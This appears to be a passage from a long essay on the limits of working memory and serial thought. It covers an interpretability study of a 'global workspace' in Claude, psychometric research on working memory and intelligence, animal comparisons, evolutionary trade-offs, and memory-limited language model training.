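A system that developed a workspace without a designer's help would provide better evidence about whether machines need one. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report something of this kind in the company's language model, Claude, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word or word fragment in Claude's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They call the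 collection of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical tool they used.

The patterns prepare words for output, but Claude also uses them for intermediate steps in its reasoning. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

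Other abilities do not depend on these patterns. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active patterns at each token over a wide range of layers, Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

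This division resembles the one between conscious and automatic processing in people, and it arose in training without anyone building it in. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for flexible thought that brains and machines both arrive at. Gurnee and colleagues were looking for the features that the theory describes, so the resemblance is less surprising than if they had found it by chance.

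### How much the machine's workspace holds

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the J-space's capacity at a few dozen concepts. In the full study, about 25 patterns are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. Many of these patterns belong to the same idea, so the capacity may not be as far above the human limit as it looks. For example, after Claude read the single word "shark", the patterns for "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean" were active too.

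To count separate ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words Claude had already read were active at any point, and only one or two in any layer. The number did not grow as the list went on. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 became active after Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The model was representing the category, much as a person might see "more letters" in Sperling's display. When the list moved to a new category, the old words stopped being active almost at once.

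The figure of six is not directly comparable with the four items people can hold. Claude was only reading the lists, while people in memory experiments are trying to remember. The method also detects only concepts with a single-token name. It shows which concepts are active but not how they are bound together, and binding seems to be where human working memory fails.

In a dual-task experiment closer to the human studies, the researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence while thinking about two other things. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they did not interfere with each other. At tokens where one was active, the other was active 46 percent of the time, close to the 53 percent expected if the two were independent. When Claude had to think about a concept and calculate 3² − 2, this overlap was 9 percent, compared with an expected 29 percent. The answer to the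 calculation appeared somewhere in the J-space in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when Claude did the calculation without the extra concept.

Claude could therefore hold two ideas easily, but calculating tended to exclude other content. People show a similar contrast between holding items and making decisions. This limited Claude only modestly, because it could hold the concept at one token and calculate at another. Dehaene and Naccache, who had proposed a test of this kind, accept that the system has a limited capacity but say it is still unclear whether its limits resemble those of humans.

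Claude also shows something like ignition. The researchers fed it blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, its internal activity reflected the proportions of the blend. A little over a third of the way through the layers, the activity settled close to one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly equal.

These results make it less likely that a narrow workspace is only an accident of the brain, since Claude has no skull or biological neurons. But Claude learned from human writing, which usually deals with one subject at a time, and it produces one token at a time. Either fact could have favoured a narrow workspace even if not every flexible thinker needs one. A system trained on several simultaneous streams of experience, and able to act on all of them, would be a better test.

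Claude's workspace also differs from a person's in having separate contents at every token, so a prompt of a thousand tokens has a thousand small workspaces operating in parallel. They use the same codes and can draw on one another's earlier results. This bears on Yang's argument because, if these codes are symbols, a common format does not force thought into a single stream.

Yang would probably deny that they are. In Yang's view, a language model is a very large continuous system that imitates the products of symbolic thought, which is why it makes mistakes with long numbers and with new combinations of familiar parts. The studies Yang cites for those mistakes date from 2018 and 2021, so they are weak evidence about current models. A more informative test would be to put two unrelated multi-step problems in one prompt, forbid the model to write out its reasoning, and see whether it solves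 both as reliably as it solves either alone.

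## Whether people and animals with more capacity are more intelligent

If narrow capacity and slow processing limit intelligence, people with more capacity or speed should be more intelligent, and increasing either should make a person more intelligent. People who can hold more in mind do tend to reason better, but training their memory has rarely improved their reasoning.

### Working memory and reasoning

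Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Psychologists often measure it with matrix tests, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of figures to find the missing one.

In 1990, Kyllonen and Christal tested reasoning and working memory in four groups of people and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that reasoning is little more than working-memory capacity. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) describes later estimates, which vary more. A meta-analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48, another of 14 data sets found 0.72, and a reanalysis that corrected some problems with the method found 0.85.

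A single test score partly reflects luck and skills specific to that test, which weakens its correlation with other scores. The higher figures come from studies that used several tests of each ability and estimated what those tests had in common. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one ability that goes with differences in the other. A correlation of 0.48 leaves 77 percent of the differences in reasoning unexplained, and one of 0.85 leaves 28 percent.

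Some of the agreement may come from overlap between the tests. Kyllonen and Christal's reasoning tests included arithmetic word problems, and one of their memory tasks was to find A when A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8. People who were good at arithmetic had an advantage in both. People who make little effort may also do badly at both kinds of test, whatever their capacity.

The correlation also depends on what people have to do with the items they remember. Repeating digits backwards correlates almost twice as strongly with intelligence as repeating them forwards. In another study, tests of storage alone explained none of the differences in reasoning beyond those that working-memory tests already explained.

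*Beyond Working Memory Capacity* (2026) attributes the link between working memory capacity and intelligence to control of attention, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist distraction. In *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, Li and Birney (2026) varied the demands on attention and the number of relations people had to combine, and concluded that the two abilities matter only in combination. If either view is right, extra storage alone would do little for reasoning. Sotala similarly doubted that adding RAM to a simulated brain would widen its working memory.

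Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) showed that we can't test whether capacity causes better reasoning by checking whether capacity and reasoning correlate more strongly on problems that require people to hold more in mind. They simulated three models in which capacity does limit reasoning, and could get almost any pattern of correlations by changing other properties of the tests.

### Fast reactions and slow solutions

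Reaction speed is less closely related to intelligence. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (2022) reports that scores on a single elementary task, such as a quick choice between two responses, typically share about 10 percent of their variation with intelligence scores. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed the scores of 1,176 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. General intelligence, which is what scores on many different mental tests have in common, had a correlation of 0.25 with a simple speed test and 0.43 with a card-sorting test that also required flexibility. The two tests therefore shared about 6 and 18 percent of their variation with general intelligence.

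According to Schirner and colleagues, reaction time predicts death better than high blood pressure does, so slow reactions may partly reflect poor general health, which could also affect reasoning.

The same people took a matrix test of 24 problems that became steadily harder. They had no time limit, and the test ended after five wrong answers in a row. Those who solved more problems took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72.

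Higher scorers may have been slower overall only because they reached the harder problems, which take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on each problem separately. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight problems but slower on the remaining sixteen.

Schirner and colleagues' explanation is that a hard matrix contains several smaller problems, and a person has to hold the partial results in mind until they fit together. Someone who decides too early will get the answer wrong. To find out how brains might differ in this, they built computer models of 650 participants' brains, one for each person. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to scans of that person's nerve fibres. The researchers adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between regions until activity in the simulated regions rose and fell together in the same pattern as in the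 person's brain scans.

They then connected each model to a small decision circuit in which two groups of neurons, each standing for an option, compete until one suppresses the other. In the models of slower people, the input to this circuit was weaker and more synchronised. The circuit took longer to decide, gathered more evidence and made fewer mistakes. Weaker input also made its memories harder to overwrite, which protects a partial result from distraction but is a disadvantage when the task keeps changing. On this account, thought is slow partly because more speed and flexibility would mean less accuracy and stability.

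The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Among individuals, average synchrony between brain regions correlated at only 0.13 with the time taken to solve the matrices, and had no detectable correlation with general intelligence. The paper's much larger correlations are between group averages, which leave out most of the variation between individuals. Schirner and colleagues also accept that models with thousands of adjustable parameters might explain the same data in many other ways.

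The finding that better solvers are slower on hard problems has stronger evidence, but it has other possible explanations. The times cover only correct answers, so if some low scorers guessed quickly and happened to be right, they would make low scorers as a group look fast on the hardest problems. Better solvers may also be more willing to persist.

The time a person spends on a problem depends on the number of steps and the time each step takes. Higher scorers were faster at simple tasks, so they may also have done each step of the hard matrices faster but taken many more steps. The finding therefore does not mean that slow processing helps.

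### Filling and training working memory

Experiments can show whether capacity affects reasoning by changing how much capacity people have available. Hagemann and colleagues had sixty people solve matrix problems while doing one of four other tasks, each meant to burden a different part of working memory. Burdening the part that directs attention and processing lowered their scores, and explained 15 percent of the differences between people's scores. In a second experiment, the same burden explained 40 percent of the differences in scores on working-memory tests.

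Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working memory contributes to reasoning but that other abilities must too. The 15 percent is a poor measure of how much working memory contributes, because the extra task filled only part of it. The extra task may also have impaired reasoning by requiring decisions. If people can make only one decision at a time, those decisions would interrupt reasoning even when working memory had plenty of room for the partial results.

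Some researchers instead try to raise capacity through training. Many use the n-back task, in which people see or hear a sequence of items and signal when the current item matches the one a set number of steps earlier, such as three. In 2008, Jaeggi and colleagues reported that adults who practised a version with two sequences at once, for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days, improved on tests of fluid intelligence, and that those who trained for more days improved more.

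The result has not replicated well. In a 2012 study by Chooi and Thompson, people who trained for 20 days became 44 percent better at the n-back task but improved no more than untrained people on matrix problems or on a different test of working memory.

Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, combined the results of training studies in healthy adults and expressed the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale.

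| Type of test | Gain from training (standard deviations) | Equivalent on an IQ scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks very similar to the trained one | 1.14 | 17 points |
| Other working-memory tasks | 0.18 | 3 points |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.007 | 0.1 points |

The programmes that improved working memory most did not improve fluid intelligence any more than the others did.

These results are weaker evidence against the importance of capacity than they look, because the training hardly raised capacity. If the whole 0.48 correlation arises because working memory improves reasoning, a gain of 0.18 standard deviations in working memory should raise reasoning by 0.48 × 0.18, or about 0.09 standard deviations. The margin of error on Rodas and colleagues' estimate for fluid intelligence runs from −0.11 to 0.12, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. If the correlation were 0.85 and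 entirely causal, reasoning should have risen by about 0.15, which is outside the margin. The training studies therefore count against the claim that reasoning is little more than working memory, but they are compatible with working memory having a moderate causal role.

The kind of training may matter. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, compared two kinds. In one, people repeat lists, and in the other they continually replace the items they are holding in memory, as in the n-back task. List training improved abilities outside working memory by 0.008 standard deviations and replacement training by 0.12, but the difference could be due to chance.

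Even a gain of 0.12 may not be real. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music lessons, chess and exercise games, and also found an average gain of 0.12 on abilities very different from those trained. The gain fell to zero when they counted only studies whose comparison groups also did some activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. People who know they are receiving training may try harder on the final tests. Fu and colleagues did not require an active comparison group, so part of the gain they found may come from this extra effort.

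The main counterexample is *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children’s Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which children aged six and seven trained their working memory during ordinary lessons. The children improved substantially at working-memory tasks, and also at geometry, fluid intelligence tests and resisting impulses. In an earlier version of the paper, Berger and colleagues reported that the benefits outside working memory became fully visible only after 12 to 13 months. Three to four years after the training, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

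The delay suggests that extra working memory may help children learn more from each lesson, so that the benefit builds up over a year of school. Most studies of adults test reasoning soon after training ends, so they would miss such an effect. But this is one trial, and the children may have gained something else from the training, such as the habit of concentrating.

### Comparing people with other animals

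Differences between people are small compared with differences between species. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute human intelligence to a general increase in how much information per second a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They reject the common view that it comes from a special adaptation, such as a gift for grammar or for understanding other minds. This capacity is broader than throughput, which counts only the information that selects actions.

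They point out that other animals partly succeed at many supposedly human abilities, and tend to fail when a task involves more items. A bonobo that had heard spoken language since infancy could distinguish "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". It had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has simpler logic but one more thing to keep track of.

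Species also differ on tasks that seem unrelated to language or social life. In one, an animal has to find the odd one out among three objects. Chimpanzees took about 2,200 attempts to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys about 3,500, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 200, and six-year-olds about 100. On a test of recognising recently seen items, pigeons' memories faded about three times as fast as monkeys', and monkeys' about three times as fast as people's.

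Small differences in memory could have large effects because some patterns appear only in longer sequences. A learner that can hold only three items will see AB or ABA but never the repetition in ABAB. Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a model that searches for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. With short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could do no better than memorise it. Useful rules began to appear once the model could hold more than four or five items. If people hold about four, they are near the point where extra capacity would let them find new kinds of pattern, although they can already get past this limit by grouping items into chunks or writing them down.

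The best-known evidence against a general human advantage comes from a chimpanzee called Ayumu. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa showed chimpanzees and university students scattered numerals, then covered them with white squares. The participants had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80 percent of the time and the students about 40 percent.

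However, Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, Silberberg and Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe chimpanzees that had trained for a year, completing about 10,000 trials. These chimpanzees were about as accurate as people with five numerals, but with six they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people. Ayumu's performance therefore shows that chimpanzees can take in a brief display about as well as people can, but not that they have more working memory in general. They do much worse than people in games that involve finding matching pairs of cards.

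A deeper problem with Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory is that they don't measure capacity separately from what it is supposed to explain. They treat slow learning as a sign of low capacity, and also say that low capacity makes animals learn slowly. Neuron counts would be a more independent measure. They report that crows and their relatives have neurons packed about as densely as monkeys' and do about as well as monkeys on many tasks. But species with more neurons also differ in many other ways, including what they eat, how long they take to grow up and how willing they are to work for an experimenter. Children also have language and understand instructions, so comparing species does not isolate the effect of capacity.

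### How much capacity a set of tasks requires

A mathematical model can isolate the effect of capacity, which comparisons between people or species cannot do. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (2025), Turner, Arumugam and colleagues calculated how well an agent could do if its only limit were the number of bits it could use to represent its situation. They define a task's complexity as the fewest bits the agent needs to perform it perfectly.

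If an agent can move only left or right along a row of cells, and two rewards are both to its right, it can collect them by always moving right. It never has to tell one situation from another, so the complexity is zero. If one reward is on each side, the agent has to go one way and then turn back, so it must distinguish when to go left from when to go right. This takes one bit if the two are equally common.

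An agent with no capacity can make only one fixed choice in the second task, so every step towards one reward takes it further from the other. Even part of a bit lets it do better, and 0.53 bits is enough to choose correctly nine times in ten, as in the example of calling out coin tosses. With a full bit, it makes no mistakes and the rewards no longer conflict.

Turner and colleagues prove a general limit on how much an agent can lose through lack of capacity:

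V* − V ≤ √D(R) / [√2 (1 − γ)²]

V* is the total reward that an agent with unlimited capacity can expect, and V is the expected total for an agent that uses its R bits to imitate that ideal agent as closely as possible. D(R) is the average mismatch between their choices. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agents value later rewards. Once R reaches the complexity of the task, D(R) is zero, so the limited agent loses no reward.

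Below that point, the formula may be of little use. For the agent with 0.53 bits, the mismatch is 0.47 bits, or about 0.33 in the natural units the formula uses. If γ is 0.9 and each step can earn at most one point, no agent can expect more than 10 points, but the formula allows a loss of 40. It is informative only when the agent has nearly all the capacity it needs. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give a second formula that is tighter when capacity is low.

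They also simulated an agent at the centre of a three-by-three grid, with a goal that could appear in either of two places. The task was most complex when those places were opposite corners, because the two goals then required different moves at almost every step. With too little capacity, the agent specialised in one goal only if the two differed in distance or frequency. Otherwise it compromised and served both equally badly.

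A shortage of bits did not always hurt performance more on more complex tasks. When the possible goals were at opposite edges, one bit was almost enough for perfect performance. With less than one bit, however, the agent did worse on this task than on the more complex one with goals in neighbouring corners. Some moves lead towards both neighbouring corners, so a crude representation still helps, whereas a move towards one of two opposite edges is always a move away from the other.

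In this model, a general-purpose agent with enough capacity can be as good as a specialist at each task. This does not contradict the No Free Lunch theorem, which proves that no algorithm can do well at every possible task. As Turner and colleagues point out, the theorem assumes that all possible tasks are equally likely, whereas the real world has regularities that an agent can use in many tasks.

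The result can also be reconciled with Petri and colleagues' finding that enlarging a network does not reduce the conflict between tasks with shared codes, because the two models describe different problems. Turner's agent pursues one goal at a time and needs only to identify which situation it is in, while Petri's networks are given several tasks at once. More bits for describing a situation do not stop simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other.

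Turner's agent is also given the best possible representation for its capacity, so it never has to learn one. With more bits, it can give each situation its own code, and the model includes no penalty for doing so. A real learner would have to learn those separate codes, and Musslick and Cohen argue for shared codes because separate ones take longer to learn. The model therefore shows that enough capacity can remove conflicts between tasks, but not how much longer an agent with that capacity would take to learn the tasks.

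## Why evolution kept the limits

If a wider working memory or faster decision-making were useful and had few drawbacks, natural selection should have favored it. People whose genes gave them slightly more capacity would have left slightly more descendants, and after enough generations everyone would have it. People still hold only about four items in mind and act on about ten bits a second, which suggests that more capacity would have had drawbacks for their ancestors.

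Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this argument into a test for drugs and genetic changes meant to improve people. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? They think this question is often a good reason for caution, because attempts to improve a complicated system that nobody fully understands tend to backfire. But they describe three kinds of answer that would justify going ahead, and these apply to machines as well as drugs.

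### Three answers to the challenge

One answer is that conditions have changed. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, gives the brain's energy use as an example. Extra brain tissue was a serious burden when food was often scarce, but many people today would happily burn more calories for more mental energy. Similarly, being easily distracted helped hunter-gatherers, who had to watch for predators and enemies, but it hinders an office worker who has to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours.

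Another answer is that evolution could not have produced the design. No animal could have evolved silicon chips, which is a good explanation for why nerve signals are so much slower than electronic ones. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that this answer fails if evolution could have reached the same result by other means. A second stream of decisions would not obviously need new material, only more neurons connected in the right way.

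Evolution can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse. People might be better off with no appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may never have been able to eliminate it. Something similar could have prevented a second stream of thought, though nobody has shown that it did. Two half-developed streams competing for the same muscles and memories might have been worse than one, even if two fully developed streams with a good way of dividing resources would have been better.

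Or evolution may not have had enough time to raise the limits. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. Writing is only about 200 generations old, and in that time such a mutation would have spread from 1 in 10,000 copies to about 1.2 in 10,000. Selection has therefore had little chance to adapt people's memories to algebra or computer programming.

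The remaining explanation is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people value other things, as their use of contraception shows. A mathematician might want to hold twelve items in mind even if this did not increase the number of their children who survived. Zheng and Meister's argument that ten bits a second was enough for survival fits this explanation, because such a rate could still be far below what would be useful in science.

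Each answer implies something different about whether a machine could do better. If evolution could not reach a better design, the limit is an accident of how brains evolved. If the limit was a trade-off to save energy when food was scarce, people now have less need for it, and machines may have even less. If people want something that selection did not favour, we learn nothing about the drawbacks of lifting the limit. If none of the answers fits, lifting the limit is more likely to have a hidden drawback, which a machine might face too.

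The challenge also can't show that the drawbacks of greater capacity were large. Selection stops adding capacity when the drawbacks of a little more equal the benefits, so a tiny drawback is enough to stop it if the benefit is tiny.

### What a brain pays for size and speed

The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, of which the brain's share is about 20 watts. A brain twice as large would need roughly 400 extra kilocalories a day.

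A larger brain would raise a child's energy needs much more than an adult's. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the brain accounts for 60 percent of a newborn's metabolism, so doubling it would raise the baby's energy needs by 60 percent. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, put the share in childhood at up to 65 percent of the body's resting energy use. They report that the danger of a temporary food shortage during brain growth seems to have held back the evolution of larger brains in mammals.

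Energy is a good explanation for why brains are not larger, but a poor one for why people make one decision at a time. The brain uses 20 watts to run about 86 billion neurons. At that average rate, a second prefrontal cortex would use only about a quarter of a watt. Neurons in the cortex use more than average, but even several times this amount would be a small part of the energy in a person's diet.

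Signals take energy as well as tissue. Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that each spike uses so much energy that possibly fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in the cortex can be substantially active at once. Del Giudice and Crespi add that neurons capable of firing faster also use more energy per spike.

Precision also takes a lot of resources. A brain can reduce noise by averaging several signals, but the noise falls only with the square root of their number. Averaging four independent signals halves the noise, which adds about one bit of precision. A second extra bit takes sixteen signals and a third takes sixty-four. If those sixty-four signals each carried a separate message, they could convey far more information in total. This favours many slow, imprecise channels working in parallel, and Del Giudice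 and Crespi report that connections in the visual system seem to maximise the information sent per unit of energy rather than the total amount of information. A digital computer mostly avoids this problem because it needs only one more wire to send a number with one more bit.

A brain can also speed up its signals by thickening its axons, the fibres that carry them. In an axon with a fatty insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes twice the diameter and four times the volume. Without the sheath, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling it takes sixteen times the volume. Thicker axons also push neurons farther apart, so signals have farther to travel. Neurons in the hearing system have unusually thick axons because they have to keep up with high-pitched sounds, but a brain could not have axons this thick everywhere.

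Birth also constrains brain size, because walking upright limits how wide the birth canal can be. More of the brain's growth could happen after birth, but a longer childhood was far riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

| What a brain pays | What a machine pays |
|---|---|
| Food for neurons and spikes | Electricity, and cooling to remove the heat |
| Thick axons for fast signals | Much less for the same speed, though wires still take up space and cause delay |
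| Repeated signals for precision | Extra digits, which are far cheaper |
| A head small enough for birth | Nothing comparable |
| A long, vulnerable childhood | Training, which takes data, time and electricity |

A single chip for running large AI models can draw hundreds of watts, more than a human brain uses, but its owner can buy more electricity. These constraints are therefore mostly trade-offs for brains, and machines face them in a different form that is easier to manage.

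### What one ability costs another

A machine with unlimited electricity might still have to give up one mental ability for another. Del Giudice and Crespi sort such trade-offs by four properties of any system with a function, natural or artificial. Performance is how well the system does its job, and efficiency is how little time, energy and machinery it uses. Robustness is how well it copes with damage and noise. Flexibility is how wide a range of situations it can handle.

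For example, someone can learn a route to work as a habit or learn a map of the town. The habit is quick and takes little memory. The map takes more memory and thought, but when a bridge closes, the person can work out a new route by changing only one fact. Someone who relies on habit has to learn a new route by trial and error. A robot choosing between the same two methods would face the same trade-off.

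Specialising can also make new learning harder. Del Giudice and Crespi describe a 2006 study that compared London taxi drivers, who memorise the layout of the city, with bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers were worse at learning new spatial information. One part of their hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, was larger than in the bus drivers, and another part was smaller.

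Mental abilities can trade off against each other even though people with more working memory tend to reason better and react faster, because some people have more resources to divide among their abilities. Someone on a fixed budget who spends more on a house has less left for a car, but rich people tend to have both larger houses and better cars. Del Giudice and Crespi suggest that healthy nerve fibres may be the brain's equivalent of wealth, since they carry signals more accurately and use less energy. To find a trade-off, researchers have to change one ability in a person and see what happens to that person's other abilities.

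Drugs that sharpen attention are one way to do this. In 2005, Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009, Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamine and asked them to find a word that linked several others. People who had done badly without the drug improved, and people who had done well got worse.

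These results make sense if there is a best amount of focus and some people are already near it. Suppose each berry bush starts with 100 berries, a picker gathers half of what is left each minute, and the next bush is five minutes away.

| Time at each bush | Berries per minute, including the walk |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.3 |
| 2.7 minutes | 11.0 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 |

The picker does best by leaving when the picking rate falls to the average for the whole trip, after about 2.7 minutes. A drug that made people stay longer would help someone who tended to leave after one minute and harm someone who already left at the right time. A robot would face the same trade-off. But the trade-off is about how long to concentrate, and it doesn't explain why an animal with enough arms couldn't pick from two bushes at once.

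The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing. He may have remembered so much detail that he could not pick out what stayed the same. But we can't conclude from one unusual case that a good memory causes this difficulty.

Del Giudice and Crespi also point out that a better design can sometimes improve two properties at once. A trade-off limits the best possible system, and nobody knows how close the human brain is to that optimum.

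### Whether a small memory helps a learner

Some researchers go further and argue that a small memory is itself useful. The computer scientist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer suggests in the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021) that a narrow working memory may have pushed people to develop language and other tools for combining ideas. He draws on the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa's cognitive trade-off hypothesis and on the belief that many other primates have better working memories than people. That belief rests largely on tests like Ayumu's, and people did just as well as Ayumu when they practised as much. Without a clear difference in memory between the species, there is little evidence of a trade-off.

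A better-developed version concerns how children learn languages. Deaf people who first learn a sign language after early childhood usually have more trouble with its grammar than people who have used it since birth. In 1990, the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn grammar better because they remember less, an idea known as "less is more".

To see how this might work, suppose a child hears a word with three parts while watching a scene with three features. Any part or combination of parts could express any feature or combination of features. Three items can be taken singly or together in seven ways, so a learner who takes in everything has 7 × 7 = 49 possible pairings to consider. A learner who can hold only one part and one feature at a time has 3 × 3 = 9. If the language builds its words from small meaningful pieces, such as the "-s" in "dogs", the right pairings are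 among those nine. If the meaning belongs to the whole word, the learner with the smaller memory will miss it.

Jeffrey Elman tested a related idea in 1993 with small neural networks that read sentences in an artificial language one word at a time and predicted the next word. A verb might have to agree with a noun several words earlier, as in "The dogs that chase the boy run". The networks did poorly when trained on the full language from the start. They succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences, and also when he gave them the full language but at first erased their memory every few words. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) points out that simpler material and a smaller memory are different explanations for why starting small might help, and that only the smaller memory supports Newport.

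In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found no benefit from starting small. Their networks learned at least as well when they were trained on the full language from the beginning, and starting small became a disadvantage when the sentences followed realistic rules about which nouns go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's networks had learned poorly because their initial connection strengths were too close to zero, not because they had a larger memory.

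Children may also learn languages well for reasons unrelated to memory. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu et al., 2025) found that language models do not naturally show a critical period, a stage of life after which learning a language becomes harder. The models showed one only when the researchers made their existing connections harder to change partway through training. Adults may likewise find languages harder to learn because their brains have become less adaptable, whatever their memory capacity.

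### When a restriction saves data

There is a sound statistical reason why a restricted learner can sometimes do better. The average squared error of a prediction, leaving aside unavoidable noise, is

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains no matter how much data the learner gets. Variance is the error from relying too heavily on chance features of a particular sample. Restricting a learner usually increases its bias and reduces its variance.

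Suppose a passenger wants to know the average delay on each of ten bus routes. Delays on any one route vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 4 minutes, while the routes' true averages differ from the overall average by about 1 minute. The passenger can estimate each route's average separately or use one average for all ten.

| Trips on each route | Error with separate averages | Error with one average |
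|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16/4 = 4 | 1 + 16/40 = 1.4 |
| 100 | 16/100 = 0.16 | 1 + 16/1,000 ≈ 1.02 |

Ignoring the differences is better with four trips on each route, but much worse with a hundred. A restriction that suits the problem can therefore help any learner, whether a brain or a computer, when it has little data. The advantage should disappear as data accumulate.

The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued in the 1990s that a small working memory has a different advantage. It makes people judge from small samples, which helps them notice that two things go together. A correlation in a small sample is typically a little stronger than the true one, and very strong correlations turn up more often. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson replied in 2005 that small samples also produce many correlations where none exists.

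We can compare the two arguments by imagining a learner who sees either 7 or 28 pairs of measurements, such as the size and sweetness of individual fruits. The true correlation is 0.4 in half of all cases and zero in the other half.

| Result in the sample | 7 pairs | 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6, true correlation 0.4 | 32% | 9% |
| Above 0.6, no true correlation | 8% | 0.04% |
| Above 0.2, true correlation 0.4 | 70% | 87% |
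| Above 0.2, no true correlation | 33% | 15% |

Kareev is right that a learner who notices only correlations above 0.6 will detect the real one more often with seven pairs than with 28. But the learner with 28 pairs can respond to weaker evidence. If both learners treat any correlation above 0.2 as real, the one with seven pairs is right about 69 percent of the time and the one with 28 about 86 percent. A small sample is an advantage only if missing a real correlation is much worse than believing in a false one, and even then the learner with more data could lower its threshold.

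A small working memory also does not limit a learner to small samples. A neural network's connections can retain the effects of thousands of examples without the network holding any of them in working memory. People, too, learn from experiences they no longer remember individually.

### Language models with fading or growing memory

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can learn grammar without a small memory. They can access every word in their context window equally easily. But they learn from far more language than any child hears, so restricting their memory might still help them learn from less.

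Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, gave a small transformer a memory that grew during training. They trained it on about 5 million words of speech to children and reduced the attention weights on earlier words, with larger reductions for more distant words. At first, a word five tokens back received only 0.7 percent (e⁻⁵) of the weight it would otherwise have had. They multiplied the penalty by 0.6 after each pass through the data, so after five reductions the word received about 68 percent.

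They then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, a test on which guessing scores 50 percent.

| Memory during training | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Limited by a fixed amount | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Growing | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Shrinking | 56.5% | 52.9% |

The gain was uneven. On questions about the case of pronouns ("he" or "him"), the score rose from 71 to 95 percent, but on subject–verb agreement it stayed at 50 percent, no better than guessing. On ellipsis, where the reader has to supply missing words from earlier in the text, it fell from 73 to 43 percent. Mita and colleagues suggest that such sentences require a large memory from the start. The model with a shrinking memory also took the test with its memory at its smallest, so its low score is partly due to that small memory and not only to the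 order of training.

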